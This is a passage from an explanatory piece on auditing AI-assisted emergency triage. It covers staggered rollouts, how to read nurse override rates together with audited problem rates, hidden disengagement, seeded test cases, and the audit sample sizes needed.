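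Different starting dates are not enough by themselves to show that a decline is real. The launch of TriageGO was staggered too, but Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it. Each site's comparison is between different halves of the year, so seasonal illness can affect it. Visits also rose by 9.6%, so at a constant rate the number of problems would have risen by the same percentage.

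Randomizing the order in which sites start helps less when there are few sites. If four hospitals start one at a time, there are only 24 possible orders, so even a result that fits the actual order better than any other has a one in 24 chance of arising by luck. Nurses who work at several sites can also bring what they learned to a site that has not started yet. Retraining the model is even harder to stagger, because sites that share a model all receive the new version at once unless the hospital group keeps the old one running at the later sites.

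### Reading the override rate and the problem rate together

The audited problem rate shows whether decisions improved, and the override rate can help explain why. Each combination of changes in the two rates has a natural interpretation and at least one serious alternative.

| Override rate | Audited problem rate | What it fits | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Learning: the AI makes fewer errors, or nurses make fewer needless overrides | Patients are easier to triage this season |
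| Falls | Steady or rises | Disengagement: nurses check less and let more errors through | Nurses have dropped needless overrides, while sicker patients or crowding kept problems up |
| Rises | Falls | Better vigilance: nurses catch more of the AI's errors | A software update replaced subtle errors with obvious ones |
| Rises | Steady or rises | Needless overrides: nurses distrust the AI too much | The AI got worse, and nurses caught only some of the additional errors |

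The second row deserves the most attention because a manager who sees only the override rate may mistake disengagement for success. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases throughout, and nurses start with an override rate of 8%, catching 45% of the errors and overriding 3.9% of the correct outputs. The override rate then falls to 5%. This would be an excellent result if nurses were still catching 45% of the errors but overriding only about 0.6% of the correct outputs. But the rate would also be 5% if they were still overriding 3.9% of the correct outputs and catching only 15% of the errors.

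The audit can distinguish a real decline from an apparent one if reviewers also record the right triage level for each case, which gives the detection rate in each period. Seeded cases provide a second check that does not depend on which patients arrived. If nurses miss many more of the seeded errors than they did a year ago, the drop in logged overrides probably reflects worse error detection.

Disengagement can stem from lost skill as well as low motivation. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to oversee it, because they lack practice and feedback. A nurse who has lost that expertise may still be checking as carefully as ever, so a reminder to pay attention will not help much. She needs practice triaging patients without the software.

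Breaking the rates down by group can also reveal differences that don't show in the average. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* gives the example of a senior specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior physician who accepts most of them. If feedback makes experienced nurses override less and new nurses override more, the overall rate may hardly change. The audit has to be large enough to show whether each group's decisions improved. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 decisions per period in each group.
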